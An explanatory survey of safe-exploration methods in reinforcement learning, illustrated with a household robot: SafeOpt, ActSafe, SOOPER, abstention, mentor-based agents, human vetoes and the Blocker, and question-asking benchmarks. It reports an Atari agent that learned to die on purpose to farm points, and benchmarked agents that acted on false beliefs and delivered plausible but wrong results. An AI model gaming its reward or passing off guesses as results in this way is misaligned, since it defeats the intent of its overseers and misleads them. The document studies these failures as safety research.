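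Suppose the hospital robot wakes patients by speaking to them and wants to find the best loudness. Patients rate their discomfort from 0 to 10, and the average must not exceed 5 at any loudness the robot tries. The nurses know that 40 decibels is fine. They also assume that average discomfort changes by at most half a point per decibel. After some trials at 40 decibels, the robot is confident that the average there is no higher than 2. At 46 decibels it can then be no higher than 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5, so the robot may try anything up to 46. In general, it may try a new loudness x′ if it has already tested some loudness x for which

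u(x) + L·|x′ − x| ≤ 5.

Here u(x) is the highest average discomfort at x that still fits the ratings, and L is the assumed maximum rate of change.

At 46 decibels the ratings are better than the worst case, and the robot becomes confident that the average there is at most 3.4, which clears everything up to 49.2. If the bound at 49.2 is 4.6, the robot can go up to 50. Its steps get shorter as it approaches the limit, and it can locate the limit roughly without crossing it. More trials at the same loudness also help, because they lower u(x). An agent like this therefore sometimes tests a setting that is unlikely to be the best, because a good result there would clear new ones.

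The method fails if the assumption about similarity is wrong. If patients sleep through 45 decibels but wake in a panic at 46, the robot's first step is too far. The method also cannot reach an acceptable behavior when the steps leading to it are unacceptable. The robot at the front door would never learn to both announce visitors and let them in, because the family finds either step alone unacceptable.

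As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, report that methods of this type have worked well on real equipment, but only for policies with a few adjustable numbers, because the methods keep an explicit record of what is safe. Their own method, ActSafe, applies the idea to whole policies. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds and keeps track of every model that still fits the data. For each policy it calculates P(π), the highest expected cost under any of these models. A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ with

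P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act, just as L·|x′ − x| limits how much loudness can differ.

ActSafe first ignores reward. In each episode, it picks the policy in the safe set whose results it can predict least well. The new data rule out some of the models, which lowers P for many policies, so more of them enter the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to pursue reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also prove that the agent ends up close to the best policy that the safe set can grow to include, though a better one may lie across a gap that the set cannot cross.

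The proof requires a number of episodes that grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes. The rule for admitting policies is also very cautious. For example, if episodes have 20 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can cost more than 20. Yet D is about 4 for a new policy whose every action differs from the old one's by a thousandth of a unit, if costs and situations change by at most one unit per unit of action and the random noise is a tenth of a unit.

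For harder tasks, As and colleagues therefore use a simpler version with neural networks. It accepts any policy whose estimated cost stays within budget under each of several learned models.

In tests with a simulated pendulum, the version of ActSafe closer to the theory stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. Two comparison methods, one that trusted its best guess about the environment and one that ignored safety, violated them. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward. The neural version controlled simulated robots from camera images and violated the limits much less than earlier methods did, but it first had 200,000 steps of practice in which safety did not count. Although this practice made up less than 5% of its data and is harmless in a simulator, it would be the most dangerous part of the process in somebody's home.

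### Handing over to a safe policy

A designer who has a cautious policy that already works can let the agent experiment and have the cautious policy take over when things get risky. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed a method of this kind called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has run up so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what will follow if it takes the action and then lets the cautious policy finish. Leaving out discounting, it goes ahead only if

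cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d.

Otherwise the cautious policy acts. A driver exploring the desert follows the same rule if she continues only while she has enough fuel to get home.

If the agent has used 6 of a budget of 10, it may take an action with a pessimistic estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5. The estimate includes an extra margin wherever the agent's model of its environment is uncertain, so the agent hands over control often early in learning. As the model improves, the margin shrinks and the agent can go further before handing over.

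The agent does most of its learning in simulated runs of its own model, where it can take risks freely. A run ends when the agent would have to hand over to the fallback policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from there. If a run collects 30 points before the hand-over and the fallback is estimated to earn another 15, the run scores 45. If a different route earns 80 points without a hand-over, the agent learns to prefer it. Handing over needs no separate penalty, because the agent loses whatever it could have earned by continuing safely. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations that its model predicts badly, so that the safe set keeps growing.

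Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within budget in every episode and that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. ActSafe has no such regret guarantee during learning and may perform very badly until it begins to pursue reward.

The proof makes the strong assumption that, from every situation, the fallback's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. A perfect record of driving at 20 miles an hour doesn't show that a driver could take over a car heading for a wall at 80. The fallback also has to cope with situations it would never have got into by itself.

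In simulated tests, the researchers trained fallback policies under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. It kept the measured cost within the limit on all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its fallback policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. These results are encouraging for machines whose failures are visible and whose operators can reset them. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems for later work, which are enforcing limits in particular situations instead of on expected totals, and handling agents that never restart.

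### Testing a plan in many possible worlds

Both methods depend on a worst case over all models of the environment that fit the data, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. ActSafe and SOOPER add penalties for uncertainty instead, which can make an agent needlessly cautious. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst case with a random sample of possible models. The agent accepts only policies that stay within a slightly stricter safety limit in every sampled model.

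This works if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. The researchers calculate how many are enough:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−k(B²/2 + φ))).

Here k is how many numbers describe a situation, B limits how far the truth can be from the agent's initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, the agent needs about 1,200 models if two numbers describe a situation, about 490,000 if four do, and 30 trillion if ten do. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and report safe learning in simulation and on real robots. But as with ActSafe, the guarantee applies to a version of the method more demanding than one would want to run on a complicated machine.

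They also explore differently. ActSafe explores first and pursues reward later, while SOOPER adds an exploration bonus whose size designers have to tune. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to yield a minimum amount of information. If the most rewarding policy already meets that minimum, the agent follows it. A household robot with this rule would experiment only when its ordinary work no longer gave it enough information.

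### Doing nothing

An agent without a reliable fallback may still be able to refuse to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this in a simple model. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits by following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent learns how good committing was only if it commits, so abstaining teaches it nothing.

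In the model, unfamiliarity is the distance x from a typical familiar situation, where the old policy is beneficial. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L = 1 and the reward is 1 at x = 0, the reward at distance x is at least 1 − x.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent has to take this distance into account. Suppose the distance is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward is 1 − x, an agent that commits in the first round whatever it sees has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every option once.

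Their second result is that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and every situation is at distance 1,000. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 points in the second. Either way, its loss in one of the worlds is about as large as the number of rounds. This resembles the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the agent can decline to press a button, which avoids disaster but can mean missing all the available reward.

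Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut offer an algorithm that marks out a trusted region around familiar situations. The agent always abstains outside this region. Inside it, the algorithm divides the region into small cells, and the agent commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. The agent takes risks readily within the region because the algorithm treats any loss there as acceptable.

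The radius of the trusted region is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds the agent will run, or about 7 for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million. An agent with more time left can make up for larger losses, so the algorithm lets it take larger risks. This makes sense for money, but not for the grandmother's photographs, which can't be replaced however long the family keeps the robot. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model doesn't include errors that are irreparable no matter how long the agent runs.

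The average loss per round approaches zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but it may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the part of the bound that comes from learning inside the region is proportional to

T^(−1/(n + 2))

after T rounds, leaving out logarithms. For a million rounds this is 0.01 with one number and 0.32 with ten. The logarithms are large, too. Even with one number, a million rounds are too few for the full bound to beat an agent that always abstains, which loses at most 1 point per round. A second part of the bound covers the rounds in which the agent abstains because the situation is too unfamiliar, and for some distributions it is larger still.

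Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested quitting as a form of abstaining with 12 language models, which worked as agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools. The researchers told the models that they could quit if a task seemed too risky. With a few added sentences of explicit instructions about when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But these instructions also remind a model to think about risk, and the reminder alone might have made it more careful. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give other agents the same warnings but no permission to quit.

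Abstaining also has to be safe, and often it isn't. A car that stops in the fast lane because it sees something unfamiliar may cause a crash. A robot that quits while holding a pan of hot oil can still burn someone. An agent that relies on abstaining should therefore decide whether to abstain before it starts a task that is dangerous to interrupt, or at least know how to stop safely partway through.

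### What safety costs in data

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, argue that limiting what an agent may try often doesn't make it take much longer to learn. Their agent explores without any reward, so that it can later find a good policy for whatever reward a designer chooses. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the safety limit by a known margin κ. It keeps to policies whose estimated cost, plus the possible error in the estimate, is within the limit, and picks the one with the greatest uncertainty.

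If the total cost of an episode can't exceed 1, a margin gives the agent surprising freedom. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the baseline costs 0.02. Before each episode the agent tosses a weighted coin. With probability p it runs a policy about which it knows nothing, and otherwise it runs the baseline. The expected cost is at most

0.02 × (1 − p) + 1 × p,

which stays within 0.10 as long as p is no more than about 8%. The agent could do anything at all in one episode out of 13 and still keep its promise. Huang and colleagues rely on mixtures of this kind in their proof, and Liaw and Plaut point out that other methods with a safe fallback use the same combination of bounded harm and a known margin to explore aggressively. The data cost is low partly because the promise is weak.

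With S situations, A actions and H steps, the best comparable method without a safety limit needs about HS²A/ε² episodes. For safe exploration, Huang and colleagues' bound is about

(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. For a fixed limit and baseline, the number of episodes therefore grows in the same way as without a safety limit, which is what the paper's title refers to. But Δ and κ can matter a great deal. If some policy costs nothing, a limit of 0.10 gives Δ = 0.10 and κ = 0.08. With ε = 0.05, the bound is then about 140 times as high as without the limit. A limit of 0.5 and a baseline cost of 0.1 would make it only about four times as high. These are upper bounds, so the true cost of safety may be smaller, but it probably isn't negligible where people tolerate very little harm.

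A safety constraint can also exclude the most informative actions. In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) consider an agent that has to estimate how much reward a given policy would earn. Each action yields a reward and a safety score, and the agent's total safety score must never fall more than a chosen percentage below what a baseline action would have earned. In an example with three actions, the baseline has an average safety score of 0.5 and a second action scores slightly higher. Each gives nearly the same reward every time, so a few trials are enough to estimate it. The third action has a safety score of 0, and its reward varies so much that the agent needs many trials to estimate its average.

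Suppose the allowed shortfall is 10%, the second action scores 0.6, and the policy under study uses all three actions equally often. The most accurate estimate would come from taking the unsafe action in about 89% of the trials. But the safety score has to average at least 0.45 per trial, so even if the agent takes the 0.6 action in all its other trials, it can take the unsafe one only 25% of the time. It therefore needs a little over three times as many trials for the same accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in such a case no method can both respect the safety limit and approach the accuracy of unrestricted sampling at the usual fast rate. They call these problems intractable, though the agent in this example can still reach the same accuracy with more trials.

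The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Huang and colleagues ask how the number of episodes grows and ignore constant multiples, while Mukherjee and colleagues compare their agent so closely with an unrestricted one that a lasting factor of three counts as failure. In both cases, the amount of data needed depends on how much room there is below the limit and on whether the agent can learn what it needs from actions that keep it within that limit. Under a stepwise limit, by contrast, the agent can't use earlier good behavior to offset a dangerous trial. If only a forbidden action would reveal the answer, no amount of data from permitted actions will replace it.

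### Whether human values supply what the methods need

All these methods need some prior knowledge before they can start. Ensuring safety without any is unrealistic according to As and colleagues, and impossible according to Huang and colleagues. The agent needs at least one way of behaving that is already safe. It also needs a way to judge how far what it has learned applies to situations it hasn't tried. In ActSafe, SOOPER and the abstaining agent, this is an assumption that similar things have similar effects. Critics can fairly object that the designers have solved the hardest part of the problem themselves.

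Engineers often have a safe starting point. Telephone networks and factory robots already run on rules that work, even if better ones exist. A similar start seems realistic for robots in most households. A robot can begin by behaving like a considerate guest, touching little, staying out of the bedrooms and doing what its hosts ask. In many situations, it can also do nothing. Neither approach is entirely reliable, since some families find a silent guest rude, but the offense is usually mild and easy to repair.

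Specifying what counts as harm is harder. ActSafe's theory and Huang and colleagues' method assume that the agent already knows this and has to learn only what its actions lead to. That assumption suits a race car, because everyone agrees that hitting a tire is bad and the car only has to learn how it skids. A household robot can often predict exactly where a grandmother's chair will end up if pushed, but it doesn't know whether anyone will mind, and a better model of the chair's motion won't help it find out. SafeOpt can handle unknown harm only if each trial produces a measurement of it, and polite people may not show that they are offended.

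Similarity is the most doubtful requirement. The effects of temperature, speed and loudness usually change gradually, so a small step from a safe setting is likely to be safe. But human values often depend on facts that make no physical difference. Taking a ladder can involve exactly the same movements with or without permission. If the robot measures distance by what its cameras see, two nearly identical actions can differ completely in how bad they are, so no limit on the rate of change holds.

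Designers can instead use a measure based on what actions mean to people. Wynn and colleagues' experiments on learned similarity suggest that this helps, and language models provide such measures without anyone writing them down. But a measure that reliably separated borrowing from stealing would already contain much of what the robot was supposed to learn. It would also need local facts that no general text contains, such as which stone is sacred.

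## Asking people instead of trying

By asking people, an agent can learn that an action is ruinous without taking it. Anyone who grew up near the sacred stone can point it out, so the robot doesn't have to move any stones to find it. If somebody in the room knows which of the two unmarked buttons is the good one, the agent can avoid the bad one by asking. On its own, it could do no better than even odds, however clever it was.

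People can help an agent in several ways:

| Form of help | What the person does | What the agent learns | Who has to notice the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Acts in the agent's place | One action this person would take | Agent |
| Demonstration | Shows the agent what to do, and the agent does it | One action this person would take | Agent |
| Veto | Watches the agent and blocks bad actions | One unacceptable action | Person |
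| Verdict | Judges an act that nobody has carried out | How good or bad that act would be | Agent |

Research papers call this person an advisor or a mentor. A program that people already trust can also fill the role.

A veto can work even when the agent doesn't detect a problem, because the person is watching anyway. Cohen and colleagues consider vetoes better than their own agent, Mentee, if the person can reliably recognize risky actions as they arise, because vetoes interfere so little with an agent that otherwise does well. But a person may act safely only because a complicated, dangerous plan would never occur to him, and then he may not recognize the plan when an agent begins to carry it out. An honest bookkeeper would never think to hide money in a chain of twelve companies, but if a program proposed the transfers one at a time, he might approve them all.

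### An advisor who never walks into a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) derived what she believed to be the first regret bound for an agent that asks for help in a world with traps. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, who acts for it. After delegating, the agent sees what the advisor did and what followed. It starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. It already knows the reward for each situation.

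The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value. In every situation, he must have at least a small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. He can otherwise be quite incompetent. An advisor who takes the best action one time in 20 and harmlessly wastes time the other 19 is good enough.

The agent explores by a form of Thompson sampling, acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. But before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in this situation, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions.

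Suppose a robot plans to put a copper pan in the dishwasher but thinks the family's cook might never do this, so it leaves the pan to her. If she puts it in the dishwasher, the robot may do the same from then on. If she washes it by hand, the robot becomes more confident that the dishwasher is wrong, and no pan has been damaged. The robot also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it accepts a small risk of error instead of asking forever about remote possibilities.

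The bound on total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the agent makes only about ten times as many delegations. The agent can therefore come close to the best possible policy even if its advisor's policy is far from it.

The worst-case bound also grows as N^(3/2), which makes it useless for long lists of hypotheses. Ignoring constants and some smaller factors, the bound for ten unknown yes-or-no facts rules out total failure only for horizons longer than about 10¹⁸ steps. For 30 facts, the horizon must be longer than about 10⁵⁴ steps. Kosoy expected that other bounds were possible, such as ones that depend on the number of situations and actions instead of the number of hypotheses.

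### Exploring through the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent bound to try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They then designed Mentee, an agent that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, rather than a finite list of hypotheses.

Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Let V be the amount by which it expects its beliefs about the environment and the mentor to change if the mentor takes over for m steps. For that length of time, the formula gives

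min(1, ηV/m),

where the designer chooses η. Mentee's chance of handing over is an average of such numbers for all lengths, with a weight of 1/2 on single steps, 1/6 on two steps, 1/12 on three, and so on. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step gives 20% for that length.

The handovers become rare because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it doesn't know 20 yes-or-no customs, and either answer to each is equally likely, it lacks 20 bits of information. It can expect at most 40 handovers that each teach it half a bit on average. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as its mentor would, but they don't give a time limit for either result.

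They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells dispensed rewards, and others were traps where the agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, because it could return to a dispenser that the mentor had found by chance. It also did better than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

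Mentee explores safely, but it can still act dangerously when it keeps control. It then does whatever it expects will bring the most reward, and its expectations may be wrong. It decides whether to hand over control based on what it could learn from the mentor, without considering danger. Suppose the cook always carries the cups to the sink, and the robot can predict this perfectly. Watching her again would teach it nothing, so it keeps control, even if it wrongly believes that throwing the cups would be faster and just as good.

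### Leaving every first time to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also make the agent cautious when it acts for itself. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

Suppose a robot can clear the table plate by plate, which is worth 0.5 in every model, or carry the plates in a stack. The stack is worth 0.9 in one model, with a probability of 60%, and 0.1 in two others, with probabilities of 36% and 4%. On average the stack is worth 0.58, so an agent that maximizes expected reward carries the stack. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the 60% and 36% models. The stack is worth just 0.1 in the second of these, so the agent takes the plates one by one.

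To decide whether to hand over control, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It hands over if, under those models, the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst case plus a random extra amount. In the example, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor carries stacks, and the extra amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws the favorable model 60% of the time. The mentor would then earn 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, so the agent hands over if the extra amount is less than 0.4, which has a 20% chance. It therefore hands over 12% of the time, which gives it a chance to learn whether stacks are safe.

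Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes anything that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. They only have to give the agent a class of models rich enough to include a program that could recognize it. For a given event, the agent keeps this promise throughout its life with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

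where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The factor c compares this with the initial probability of a model that is identical until the event happens, but gives zero reward forever afterwards.

The proof relies on this second model. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the second one. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps that model under consideration, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan. If every plan has a worst case of zero, it hands over to the mentor.

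Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent stood in the hall forever because it, too, expected disaster if it moved. The pessimistic agent can get past such an expectation because its mentor can try an action first. Once the mentor has opened the curtains without disaster, the agent can rule out the model in which opening them ruins everything.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 1/1,000, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 95% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the probability of the true model. If that probability reaches one half, a β of 0.999975 is enough for the same guarantee. The agent also avoids good things that have never happened, and the guarantee ends once the mentor has caused the event. The calculations are practical only for very simple classes of models. The result about matching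 the mentor's reward again has no time limit.

### Fewer and fewer questions

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved a result with a definite rate for an agent that never restarts, can make irreparable mistakes, and may never see the same situation twice. The agent doesn't observe its reward and learns only by asking a mentor what he would do in the present situation. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both shrink toward zero.

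The agent must be able to use an answer in more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this *local generalization*. If the agent does in situation s what the mentor would do in situation s′, its risk of disaster differs from the mentor's by at most

L·‖s − s′‖,

which is a constant times the distance between the situations. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly right for a spot of 3.1 millimeters. If the danger rises abruptly at 3 millimeters, the measure of distance has to put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to know how far it is from the nearest situation it has asked about.

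The proof starts from a standard learning program that predicts the mentor's choices and receives the correct answer after every prediction. Plaut and colleagues turn it into the agent they want through three successive reductions, each of which converts a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

They first let the program hear only k answers, at random moments in T steps. This multiplies the limit on its wrong predictions by roughly T/k. Next, they let the agent act on a prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a situation within a distance ε. Otherwise it asks. A wrong prediction can then add at most Lε to the risk of disaster, so R wrong predictions add at most

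L·ε·R

in total. With a suitable ε, this total risk shrinks toward zero as the planned number of steps grows, even though there are more steps on which something could go wrong.

The last reduction turns a limit on risk into a limit on lost reward. An agent that has strayed from the mentor's path can lose at most one point per step. If the total added risk of straying over 10,000 steps is 1%, the agent's expected loss is at most about 100 points, or an average of a hundredth of a point per step.

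The number of questions is still very large when many features matter. If n numbers describe a situation, it grows as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, but about 530,000 when n = 10. With n = 10, the agent would need to take 10⁴⁴ steps before it had asked questions on only 1% of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start.

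They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this gives an agent no credit for doing its best after falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided. But an agent that never sees its reward and learns only what the mentor would do can't find out that something else is better. If the cook is mediocre, the robot is guaranteed only to be about as good. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor because it knows what every situation is worth. Nobody can give a household robot that information about human values, so doing about as well as a decent person seems a more realistic aim.

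### Four and a half hours of watching

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested vetoes on agents learning three Atari games. The researchers classed certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A second program, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then permanently replaced the researcher.

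In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 5 in 1,000 frames to 1 in 10,000.

An early version had failed badly there. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained too few examples like this for it to recognize the danger. The researchers cut the death rate to a twentieth by spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in that data, but in a household, such a correction would have come only after somebody noticed the first deaths.

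Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game kept forgetting the penalty for entering the forbidden zone, and its probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. Teaching this kind of agent once that an action is terrible was therefore not enough, and the Blocker had to stay on.

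The time a person spends watching is

(time per frame) × (frames per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed as examples).

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had been careful from the start and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So a more careful agent makes its supervisor harder to train. For another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching, because the agent would take so long to reach all the ledges it could fall from. Agents that learn a game in a few dozen moves would need much less watching, but the Blocker would still need examples of catastrophes to learn from.

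The catastrophes in these games were also easy to prevent at the last moment, much as a person can stop a robot's arm just before it hits a vase. But a person can't save a family's trust at the last moment if the robot has been repeating their conversations to the neighbors for weeks.

### Judging what nobody has done

Examples of disasters can be imagined instead of taken from real attempts. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), constructs hypothetical behavior for a user to judge. It uses the judgments to learn a model of what the user wants before an agent acts on that model.

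ReQueST looks for four kinds of behavior to show the user. The first is behavior its model is most uncertain about, since the user's answers there are likely to change the model. The second is behavior the model rates very highly, which reveals whether the model rates bad behavior as good. The third is behavior with very low ratings, so that the agent can learn about dangerous situations without entering them. The fourth is behavior unlike anything it has shown before. In experiments, the learned models also worked from new starting points, and final performance was at least twice that of earlier methods.

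Before moving the grandmother's chair into the hall, a household robot could show the family a simulated video of itself doing it. If the robot expected strong approval and the family was horrified, it would learn its mistake without touching the chair. But it can only ask about acts it can imagine, and the video has to show their consequences correctly. If the robot doesn't know that the chair's legs are loose, the family may approve a move that breaks it.

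### Mentors who slip, and mentors who are slow

Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap, and no person is that reliable. If an advisor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one in 1,000 requests is nearly 10%. People run such risks without a robot too, but an agent can learn to repeat a mistake that a person made only once. If the cook absent-mindedly puts a metal bowl in the microwave and nothing happens, Kosoy's agent drops every hypothesis under which she would never do that, and then treats the action as safe.

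The person also has to answer in time. A car on a highway travels about 60 meters in the two seconds a driver might need to look up and take the wheel. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down, which is impossible on a road. They suggest that an agent could sometimes delay a doubtful action until a person has time to judge it. That suits most household questions. For example, a robot can leave the grandmother's chair where it is until someone can answer in the evening.

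People also have limited patience. Someone who gets 50 questions a day will soon approve things without thinking, and the robot will give each careless yes the same weight as a considered one.

### Whether the agent notices

An agent that decides when to ask must recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures the distance between situations perfectly, and they describe detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

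*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways to detect that the physics of a simulated lunar lander has changed, and several common detectors did poorly. If the scores are the usual ones for detectors, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One common method, which trains several models and checks whether they disagree, scored 0.67 on the change it detected most easily and 0.53 on a gradual drift. The paper's own method scored 0.96 and 0.72.

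Even a good detector leaves a lot of risk. A robot that meets 20 dangerous and unfamiliar situations a year and notices 95% of them misses one a year on average. It is also harder to detect that a family has changed its mind than that a lander responds differently to its engines. After a death in the house, the grandmother's chair looks and moves as it did before, but moving it now means something different to the family.

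### Whether the agent wants to ask

The agents in these theorems ask because their designers wrote the rule into them. An agent trained to finish tasks may get more reward by guessing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested leading AI agents on tasks from which the researchers had removed necessary information. With complete information, the agents passed 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask for the missing information, they passed 4–24%. Most typically acted on a false belief and delivered a plausible but wrong result.

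The benchmark penalizes unnecessary questions. Its score combines the share of needed questions that the agent asks with the share of its questions that were needed. An agent that asks 50 questions to get the two answers it needs scores 100% on the first measure but only 4% on the second. Training a medium-sized model on this score improved both its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks. This suggests that the weakness is not permanent. The figures for leading models date from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

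An agent has a reason to ask for missing information when it would fail a work task without it, but getting it to ask is harder when it expects the answer to be no. The robot that takes eggs from the neighbor's kitchen gains nothing by asking permission. A mentor can supply knowledge an agent lacks, but this only works if the agent already cares about the answer.

### When the family disagrees

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a single mentor with one fixed answer for each situation. A family has several members, and they don't agree. If the robot asks whoever is nearest, the grandfather may tell it to wake the baby for visitors, and the mother may tell it never to.

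The form of help then decides whose standard applies, often without anyone having chosen it. If the robot treats an action as safe once any member of the family has taken it, as Kosoy's agent would if it regarded the family as one advisor, the most permissive person sets the limit. The strictest person sets it if anyone may veto. Suppose five people each object to 10% of what the robot might do, and their objections are unrelated. Letting anyone veto blocks 41% of these actions, while requiring only one person's approval blocks 1 in 100,000. Real families agree more than this, but choosing between the two rules is still a value judgment that asking more questions won't settle.

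A mentor may also have no answer. The robot can usefully ask "What would you do in my place?" about a copper pan, but the question makes little sense when the robot can hear every room at once and wants to know whether to mention that the son was crying, because nobody in the family has ever been in that position. The robot can instead describe the situation and ask the mother whether it should speak up, but she may say yes today and regret it next week. If she says she doesn't know, the robot should keep quiet until the family has decided whether they want to find out.
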